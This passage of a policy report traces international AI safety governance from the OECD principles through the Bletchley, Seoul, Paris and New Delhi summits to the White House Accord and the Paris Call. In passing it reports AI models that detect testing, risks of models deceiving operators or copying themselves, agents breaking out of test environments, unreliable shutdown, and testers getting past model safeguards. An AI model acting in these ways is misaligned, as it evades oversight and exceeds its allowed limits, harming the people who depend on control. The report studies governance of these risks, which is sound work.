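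The tick boxes produce clearer numbers. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* counts 26 organisations that build or use agents among the 31 that reported between June and September 2026. Twenty of those 26 said they had specific ways of identifying the risks that agents bring, but only eight described looking beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. The second figure is useful because an agent with access to a company's payment system can do damage that the same model could not do in a chat window. But an organisation that ticks the box and does nothing counts the same as one with a team of testers.

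*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, identifies another gap in Version 2.0, which does not require organisations to name the risks they face or link each safeguard to a risk. A developer could describe its committees and procedures at length without mentioning, for example, that its model might help somebody break into computer networks. The study recommends that companies report against a fixed set of controls and the risks each one addresses, and points to the 72 subcategories in a framework from the American standards agency NIST. This would make reports easier to compare from year to year, but readers still could not tell from a report whether its answers were true.

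The scheme may gain some weight because it overlaps with binding rules. Ségerie and Salter, of the French safety organisation CeSIA, report in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* that 80 per cent of the questions in version 2.0 relate to requirements in the EU's AI Act or its code of practice. Of these, 58 per cent, or a little under half of all the questions, match the requirements at least partly. Companies that have collected evidence for European regulators can therefore reuse it for a public report. However, the legal duty comes from the EU, and a company not subject to EU rules can still leave the questionnaire blank.

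### One safety principle in practice

The principle on robustness, security and safety is the part of the Recommendation most relevant to concerns about frontier AI. It is relevant, for example, when a company in an adherent country operates a model that its engineers cannot reliably shut down.

The Recommendation calls on the company to apply the principle and recommends that its government promote it, but it binds neither. It is also unclear what either would have to do. Under the text, systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks, even under foreseeable misuse, and there should be means "as appropriate" to override them or take them out of service. The company might say that a shutdown command that works nine times in ten is appropriate for a research model. Its critics might disagree, and the text contains no test to settle the dispute.

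Nobody is responsible for checking whether the shutdown command works even that often. The OECD's committee studies how governments carry out the Recommendation as a whole and does not examine individual models. If the company takes part in the Hiroshima scheme, it can describe its shutdown procedure there, and the OECD will publish the description without checking it. OECD officials could watch engineers test the command only if the company invited them.

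The Recommendation also has no complaints procedure or penalties. A company that lied in a public report might face action under national consumer protection or securities law, but a national authority would have to gather the evidence and bring the case.

### What the OECD does about bribery

The OECD can host much stronger monitoring than this. In 1994 its council adopted a Recommendation against bribing foreign officials to win business. Three years later governments signed the Anti-Bribery Convention, which took effect in 1999 and requires every party to make such bribery a crime. The United States had pressed for the treaty because American law had banned these bribes since 1977, and American companies complained of losing contracts to foreign competitors that could still pay them. Soft law led to a treaty in this case, but a powerful government also had a commercial reason to want one.

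Article 12 of the convention obliges the parties to cooperate in a programme of systematic monitoring. A working group of all the parties runs it in successive rounds, starting with each country's laws and moving on to how the authorities apply them. Two other countries supply the lead examiners for each review. The examiners study the country's written answers, then spend several days there questioning prosecutors, police, judges and tax officials. They also hear from companies, lawyers, journalists and campaigners. The working group discusses their draft and adopts a report with recommendations. The country under review can comment on the report but cannot veto it, and the OECD then publishes it. A government that ignores the recommendations can expect further reviews, a delegation to its ministers and eventually a public warning.

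During these visits, examiners hear from people who may contradict the government, and the other parties decide what goes in the report. The AI principles provide for no such visits. In a similar review for AI, examiners could question a national regulator about how it checks developers' safety claims, and interview the developers' critics. They would not need access to a model's internal workings, so companies would have less reason to fear that their secrets would be exposed.

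But these are visits to countries, and the examiners have no power to search a company's offices or seize its accounts. They cannot make a witness talk, and they cannot see case files that national law keeps confidential. They can criticise a decision not to prosecute, but they cannot reverse it.

Britain tested these limits in December 2006, when its Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into arms sales by BAE Systems to Saudi Arabia. The government said that continuing would endanger national security because Saudi Arabia might stop sharing intelligence on terrorism. Article 5 of the convention forbids parties to let economic interests or relations with another state influence such cases. The working group sent examiners for an extra visit in 2008 and published a sharply critical report. Parliament passed a much stricter bribery law in 2010, partly because of pressure from the OECD,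 but the Saudi investigation stayed closed.

The same limits apply to the United States, the convention's original sponsor. In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a 180-day pause on most new cases under the American law of 1977, and the other parties could not overrule him. Examiners conducting a review of this kind for AI could find that a regulator was failing to examine a dangerous model, but they would have no right to examine the model themselves. China, which has joined neither the OECD nor the Anti-Bribery Convention, would not have to admit the examiners.

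## Bletchley and Seoul, 2023 to 2024, and whether the promises were kept

China is not in the OECD, but it endorsed the declaration that governments adopted at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. Britain had called the summit to discuss frontier AI. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as participants, including the United States, India, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

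The participants agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because the models did not behave as their developers intended, and that nobody fully understood what the models could do. Governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that companies building unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. It was unusual for the American and Chinese governments to endorse the same account of these dangers.

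The governments agreed on much less about what to do. In the declaration, they "affirm", "welcome", "recognise" and "encourage". The strongest verb is "resolve", which they use for cooperating more, supporting a scientific research network and continuing to talk. They encourage developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but only to a "context-appropriate" degree. Each country would write its own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. The only date in the text is 2024, when they plan to meet again. On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, the declaration is low on obligation, precision and delegation, and one participant would struggle to show that another had broken it.

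### Testing and a scientific report

On the second day a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI discussed testing, without China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their understanding that governments would have a growing role in ensuring that someone outside the company evaluated frontier models before and after release. Governments would "plan to" share results with other countries where a company was going to offer the model, if they could do so safely.

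Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding and quoted the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who did not want companies to "mark their own homework". But each government was to oversee evaluations of models developed in its own country, under its own laws. Most of the companies at the summit were American, so Britain needed either their consent or the US government's help to test the models that worried it most.

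Two new government bodies were to do the testing. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and US Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American counterpart the same week, which CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counts among the summit's major tangible outcomes.

Countries at Bletchley, including China, also agreed to support an international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, and provided the secretariat. Under the terms in the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), Bengio's team would only summarise existing research, not recommend policies, with advice from a panel of representatives of the participating countries.

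An interim edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in time for the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and another in February 2026. The report is not allowed to recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to accept its findings. It is separate from the scientific panel that the UN later created. Its writers have no right to obtain anything from a company, so they depend on published research and whatever developers choose to disclose. The 2026 edition warned that some models could detect when they were being tested, which makes it harder to infer from a test how they will behave in use.

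### What governments agreed in Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley adopted the Seoul Declaration. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders support creating AI safety institutes and "strive to promote" cooperation between them. In an annex, they state a "shared ambition" to develop an international network, which might share information about models, build common tests and monitor incidents. None of them had to give another country's institute access to anything.

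Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement the next day. China joined neither text but had not ruled out taking part in future, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy.

The ministers in Seoul described the risks more precisely than the Bletchley participants had. A model might meaningfully help people outside government develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the level at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Agreed thresholds could have given governments a common standard for judging models, but the French summit in February 2025 produced none, so each company continued to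 use its own.

### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day in Seoul. They included the main American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later. The full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains eight numbered commitments.

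Each company promises to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their development, including before release. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples. It must describe the technical or organisational safeguards that will keep the risk below those thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can keep the risk low enough, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. Each company was to publish all of this in a safety framework before the French summit.

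The promise not to develop or deploy is much stronger than anything in the OECD principles or the Hiroshima code. The text also requires that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the company sets the threshold, runs the assessment and decides whether its safeguards are adequate, and the text provides no penalty for breaking the promise. The company should take account of outside evaluations "as appropriate". It can withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit.

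Meta's framework shows how much can depend on the wording of a threshold. One scenario Meta wants to prevent is a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely" enable such an attack. If Meta's engineers found that a new model could do this, but a competitor already sold one that could too, Meta could argue that its own model had not reached the threshold. The danger to the network's owner would be the same, or might even be greater, because more people could now carry out the attack.

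Because the science is developing, the commitments also provide that companies' approaches to all eight "may evolve", as long as the companies tell the public and give reasons. Companies need some such freedom, since a threshold written in 2024 might turn out to measure the wrong thing. But the wording does not distinguish between improving a test and dropping the promise not to deploy.

### Testing by invitation

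The British and American institutes test models under voluntary arrangements. In August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that were to give it access to major new models before and after release. Neither institute can legally require a developer to hand over a model. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

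Testers normally send questions and tasks to a model over a remote connection and do not receive a copy of it. For some tests, the developer supplies a version with certain safeguards switched off. Otherwise the model might refuse to help with hacking, and testers could not see how well it can hack. They can study the safeguards separately by trying to get round them. Testers may have only a few weeks, or less, to work before the model is released.

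In these voluntary evaluations, the company sets the terms of access and decides whether to release the model afterwards. The institutes may recommend changes, but they don't certify that a model is safe. What they publish varies a lot. In May 2024 the UK institute released results for five models that it identified only by colours, so readers could not connect a weakness with a company. Six months later the British and American institutes named Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a joint report, which appeared about a month after the model's release. The American testers got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. Other results appear only as a summary in the developer's own safety report, and some do not appear at all.

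In April 2024 Politico reported that three of four major developers had still not given the UK institute the pre-release access they had agreed to at Bletchley, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked about this, Britain's technology department answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". Later evaluations show that access improved, but the institutes could not have compelled it and still depend on the companies' goodwill. That dependence may make them reluctant to publish harsh findings, though outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

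A British evaluation from April 2026 shows how much invited testers can learn. The institute examined Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to a limited group of organisations because of its hacking ability. Testers gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control, that they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

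The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test did not show that the model could take over a well-protected company. Still, governments got a measurement from people outside Anthropic, on a test they could repeat with the next model. Inspectors under a treaty would need tests of this kind.

Such an evaluation examines only the model, so the testers don't learn how the laboratory that built it runs its own experiments. In 2026, several companies' agents broke out of such experiments. The testers also cannot know whether the company has a more capable model that it has not offered for testing. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq before 1991.

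Nor can the institutes stop a release. The US government did stop one in June 2026, but it used export-control rules. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reports that the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguarded successor to Mythos, within days of its release. A state can therefore act quickly against a company on its own territory when it has the legal means. Other governments had no comparable power over an American company's model.

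### The network of institutes

The network that leaders had planned in Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator.

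The new name describes its work fairly well. Members run the same tests on the same models and compare results to find out whether differences come from the model or the test setup. They began with Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, so nobody had to ask for access. Later exercises tested answers in several languages and whether agents would leak confidential data or help with fraud.

This is useful preparation for any future inspection system. If two countries' laboratories get different results from the same model, a government accused of hiding something could dismiss an unfavourable finding as an error. The OPCW's proficiency tests for laboratories address a similar problem. But the network has no treaty and no right to examine a member's companies. An institute that gets access to an unreleased model cannot simply pass that access on to the others.

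### Who published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows that 12 of the 20 signatories published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six had not: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI). IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts these two as failures as well, for a total of eight.

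Some companies also missed the deadline. In February 2025 the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' promises, found that most of the original 16 had not fulfilled every part of the pledge. Its announcement, reprinted as Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), named Meta, Mistral AI and xAI among them. An earlier version of METR's list showed NVIDIA without a framework and described xAI's as a draft, so a few companies did catch up. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, and Mistral AI still had no full framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

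Three of the 12 companies that published frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had them before the Seoul pledge. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes these earlier frameworks as the inspiration for the Seoul commitments. The three companies could meet the main requirement by keeping what they had. The pledge probably made more difference to most of the other nine, because it gave them a public deadline and a model to copy.

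### How good the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues at the safety organisation SaferAI graded the 12 published frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria, which they took from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and who takes the decisions. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8. The median was 18. A company that copied the best provision from any of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

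The detailed results show that no company promised to let outside evaluators write and publish their findings without interference. Anthropic committed to third-party reviews roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, so the reviewers need not assess whether the risk was acceptable. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, usually because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 per cent.

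These grades are for documents, so a careless company with a well-written framework could outscore a careful company with a short one. Judging vague sentences also involves some opinion, though the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, since the older industries had decades to develop their rules.

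The Future of Life Institute looked at conduct as well as documents. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. Two of its companies, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had never signed the Seoul commitments. The results for the other seven can be set beside the scores from SaferAI's researchers:

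| Signatory | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues | Overall grade from the Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | No framework | D- |
| Mistral AI | No framework | F |

The institute's grades are more open to dispute. Reviewers decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and their individual grades are confidential. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company can lose credit partly for disagreeing with the institute. Even so, both exercises placed Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and found large gaps even at those two companies. In the index, no company scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

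*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) took a third approach, examining promises that companies had made to the US government in 2023. It scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. OpenAI scored 83.3 per cent, but the average was 53. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 companies receiving zero. Seoul signatories made a similar promise about the weights of unreleased models. A company that scored zero may have had security arrangements but kept them secret, possibly for good reasons. Researchers cannot check this from public documents, but an inspector with managed access could.

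### Late reports and rewritten promises

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and labelled it experimental. About three weeks later it published a short model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests, and at the end of April it published a fuller account. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. They argued that people were already using the model despite the experimental label. Google replied that it was keeping the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had checked the model.

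The parliamentarians' complaint was reasonable, since a safety report is most useful before millions of people start using a model. But a breach was hard to prove, and nobody had the authority to settle the argument. The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before deployment and to report publicly on what their models can do, but it sets no date for the report and does not define deployment.

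xAI's case is clearer. Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Its draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, which xAI published in August, no longer contained them. xAI also replaced "would" with "may" throughout a passage about its commitments, and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards.

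Google DeepMind loosened its framework too. An earlier version set a threshold for models that would substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version removed the dates and the number. It also let the company consider how little risk a release would add to what competitors had already created. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good reasons for such changes, or may be stricter internally than it is on paper. Outsiders cannot tell whether either is true unless the company explains the changes.

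Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The previous version already reflected some of this reasoning, because it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had already created most of the risk.

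The argument has some force, and Stelling and colleagues cite the long public explanation as an example of how a company can change a framework openly. Read literally, the Seoul text permits the change, because the clause on evolving approaches covers all eight commitments, including the one about not deploying. Anthropic may have complied with the wording of its Seoul promise while giving up the part that mattered most. A pledge to pause is most needed when a competitor is close behind, and the new policy no longer requires a pause in that situation.

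The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, told the institute that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The policies don't have to be read that harshly, since the companies still promise safeguards and tests. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support a pause if other leading companies stopped at the same time, on terms that everyone could verify, but none offered to pause first. A pause on those terms would need someone to verify it, and the summits had not created a body that could.

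### What the pledges achieved

Defenders of the summits can point to results that the OECD principles never produced. Britain and the United States built institutes whose staff can test unreleased models, and other countries followed. Twelve companies have published frameworks that outsiders can read, compare and criticise. Researchers could not have shown that xAI removed its thresholds if the company had never published them. All this took months, whereas a treaty might have taken a decade.

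The frameworks have also given legislators an existing practice to build on. Under the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own. It's hard to know how much of this the summits caused. The EU was already writing its AI law before Bletchley, and some companies had frameworks before Seoul. But California would have found it harder to require a kind of document that hardly any company had written.

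As critics say, a company can still rewrite its own promise, and the leading developers did so in 2025 and 2026. A fine for breaking a framework may encourage a company to promise less, or to write "may" instead of "will". A developer does not need anyone's permission to change its framework, but California's law makes material changes easier to see by requiring the developer to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

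## The summits after Seoul and the voluntary pledges of 2025 and 2026

The safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due at the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, but by then the hosts were more interested in investment. France organised the meeting with India and named it the AI Action Summit, though Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, still called it the third summit on AI safety, according to The Logic, a Canadian news site. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted €109 billion of private investment in French AI. He also promised to speed up approvals for data centres and new AI products, according to CNA's *Macron vows at summit France to 'deliver' on AI acceleration*. His model for this was the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral within five years of a fire.

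### Paris without the United States and Britain

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) sets out governments' priorities, including wider access to AI, less market concentration, better jobs and less environmental harm. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The participants also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. As at the earlier summits, they left out military uses.

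Only one short paragraph is devoted to safety. In it, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the companies' voluntary commitments, which is a minimal acknowledgement in diplomatic language. The only risk they name there is to "information integrity". They do not mention biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, and they set no date for reviewing the companies' frameworks. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, had complained that a leaked draft "fails to even mention these risks", and the final text did little to address his complaint.

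China and India signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gives the usual count of signatories, though a published list names Estonia twice and so contains only 57 states. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry. Britain cited its national interest, and said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The two governments' complaints were almost opposite, so a more demanding text might have satisfied Britain but would probably have made American support even less likely.

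The Atlantic Council's *At the Paris AI Action Summit, the Global South rises* describes the result as the breakdown of the agreement reached at Bletchley. This is a fair description of the diplomacy, in which governments dropped their plan for common risk thresholds, but it is too strong for the technical work, since the AI security institutes continued testing models together.

### New Delhi and the return of a wide consensus

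India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. By the time India published the New Delhi declaration on 21 February, 86 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, had endorsed it, along with two international organisations. No earlier summit text had been endorsed by as many governments.

The declaration is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. Its voluntary initiatives include a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy, and a shared store of tools and benchmarks for making systems trustworthy. The signatories treated security as a foundation for public trust and referred to voluntary measures led by industry. They set no threshold for frontier models and did not require anyone to test them.

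Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still sign the declaration, partly because it gave no international body any authority over a company or state.

In the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, developers promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, which could help governments follow its effects on jobs. They also promised to improve evaluations in different languages and cultural settings. This second pledge has some value for safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hindi. But neither pledge covers what a company must do if it finds that a model is dangerous, which was the main subject of the Seoul commitments.

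Switzerland agreed to hold the following summit in Geneva in 2027. Japan also wants to host one. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) records that Macron supported the idea when he met Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on 1 April.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and the government cannot enforce it in court.

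An external auditor could still learn far more than a reader of company reports, especially if it can interview staff and examine records of tests that went wrong. The audit's usefulness would depend on who chooses the auditor and what happens after a bad finding. American experience with financial audits is discouraging. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning substantial fees from the energy company, which collapsed in 2001. Congress responded with a law that created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The accord has no comparable law behind it, so a company that dismissed a critical auditor would break a promise to the president but face no legal penalty.

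It is also a domestic arrangement and gives other governments no right to see an auditor's findings, even when the model is sold in their countries.

### How the Paris Call came about

Macron took up AI safety again in June 2026, when he invited the heads of AI companies to lunch with G7 leaders in Évian. Days earlier, the American order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline had barred foreign nationals from using the company's newest models. According to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), Macron was glad that Washington recognised the danger but called its response "strictly nationalist". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, summed up the discussion as "we need something". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing.

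On 9 November Macron convened about 50 people in Paris and by video. The French presidency's list of participants, reported by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, included leaders from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, the US Treasury secretary, representatives of the UN and the OECD, and executives from seven companies. The meeting ended with the signing of a declaration, which the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It opens with a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available.

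Not all attendees signed. The Canadian prime minister's office named six states whose leaders had signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces the list, which also includes four civil-society organisations and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. At least three companies therefore signed without sending an executive to the meeting.

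Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part but are not on that first list. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists Japan among the initial endorsers, which conflicts with the Canadian account. Libnanews (2026) reports that Takaichi favoured closer cooperation on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The Call remained open to new signatures, and on 23 November Macron cited 18 leaders. Only six states were on the list at the ceremony on 9 November. Some of the other 12 may have joined in the following two weeks, so the figure of 18 should not be applied to the ceremony.

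Who didn't sign matters more than the exact number of signatories. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and neither had Google or Meta, although the heads of Google DeepMind and of Meta's AI work had been at the lunch in Évian. Only five of the 20 companies that joined the Seoul commitments, and none of the three Chinese ones, were among the first ten to sign the Paris Call.

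### The Seoul and Paris promises side by side

The two texts overlap enough for a direct comparison. The Seoul commitments were promises by companies alone, whereas governments also made promises in Paris.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Developers help qualified independent experts evaluate their models, under a common framework still to be written |
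| Risks to test for | Severe risks, which each company defines | Malicious use, especially in hacking and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons; loss of control |
| Publication | Each company publishes its own framework and reports on its models | Signatories publish non-sensitive results in standard formats, in one public repository |
| Incidents | Companies work towards sharing information | Signatories strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study a dedicated mechanism for cooperation |
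| Stopping a model | Companies do not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risk below their own threshold | Developers create means of interrupting a model's operation |
| Whistleblowers | No provision | Governments plan secure, confidential channels |
| Harm across borders | No provision | Governments clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage |

The clauses on evaluation and publication are the clearest improvement. Companies now describe their tests in different formats and at different lengths, so it is hard to tell whether one model is more dangerous than another or merely better documented. A repository with a standard format would make such comparisons possible. The signatories also intend to build on the tests that the international network of AI institutes already runs. How useful the repository is will depend largely on who decides which results are sensitive.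 Details of how a model helped with a pathogen should stay secret, but a company might be tempted to call a result sensitive when it was only embarrassing.

The Paris text is in one respect weaker than the Seoul promise on stopping a model. Means of interruption help only once a model is running, whereas the Seoul promise also covered development and release. A company could fulfil the Paris promise by building a reliable shutdown system and still decide for itself when the danger was great enough to use it.

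Libnanews notes that the French presidency's communiqué gave neither a timetable nor a system of penalties. Companies had a deadline for the Seoul frameworks, but there is none yet for setting up the Paris repository.

Suppose an agent escapes from a company's test environment and breaks into a hospital's network. If the company had signed the Paris Call, it would be expected to warn others and to have a way of stopping the agent. Other signatories could criticise it for waiting three months to issue the warning, but the Call sets no deadline. California's frontier AI law, by comparison, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Independent experts might later examine the model, if the company let them.

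### Preparation for law, or a substitute for it

Supporters of wide voluntary pledges argue that such pledges make binding rules easier to introduce later. The Seoul frameworks offer some evidence for this, since European regulators and California now require similar documents. A future law could adopt the Paris Call's standard formats and categories of serious incident after companies have tested them and found the problems. The governments that signed also made promises that will be hard to keep without legislation, such as settling who is responsible when an AI system causes damage in another country.

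Some of these governments have already asked for stronger oversight. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders endorsed, including Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they wanted mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN members to explore a new institution that could "enable verification". That statement is not binding either. Canada, Finland and Norway signed the Paris Call seven weeks later, so they evidently did not see a voluntary agreement as a substitute for stronger oversight.

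Critics worry that governments will use such agreements to avoid passing laws. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris Call, but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before". He referred to Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town where an attacker killed several people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier but decided that the case did not meet its own standard for telling the police. A legal duty to report might not have prevented the attack, but OpenAI would not have set the standard alone.

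The American accord fits this criticism better than the Paris Call does. Trump told the UN General Assembly a week before signing the accord that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). His government was offering self-regulation instead of common rules, at least at the international level.

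So far the pledges seem to have led to law mainly where legislators already wanted it, as in Europe and California. There is little sign that they have changed the position of any government that opposed regulation. They have not always changed companies' conduct. In June 2026 Mistral AI still had no full version of the framework it had promised in Seoul, and five months later it signed the Paris Call.

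Wider participation can also weaken an agreement's content. More than fourteen times as many states backed the New Delhi declaration as backed the Paris Call on its first day, but the declaration contains far less on frontier risk. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI a priority of his country's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, whose signatures would matter most, so British negotiators may have to choose between keeping the detail agreed in Paris and getting those two countries to sign.

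## The United Nations, 2023 to 2026: advisory body, scientific panel and Security Council

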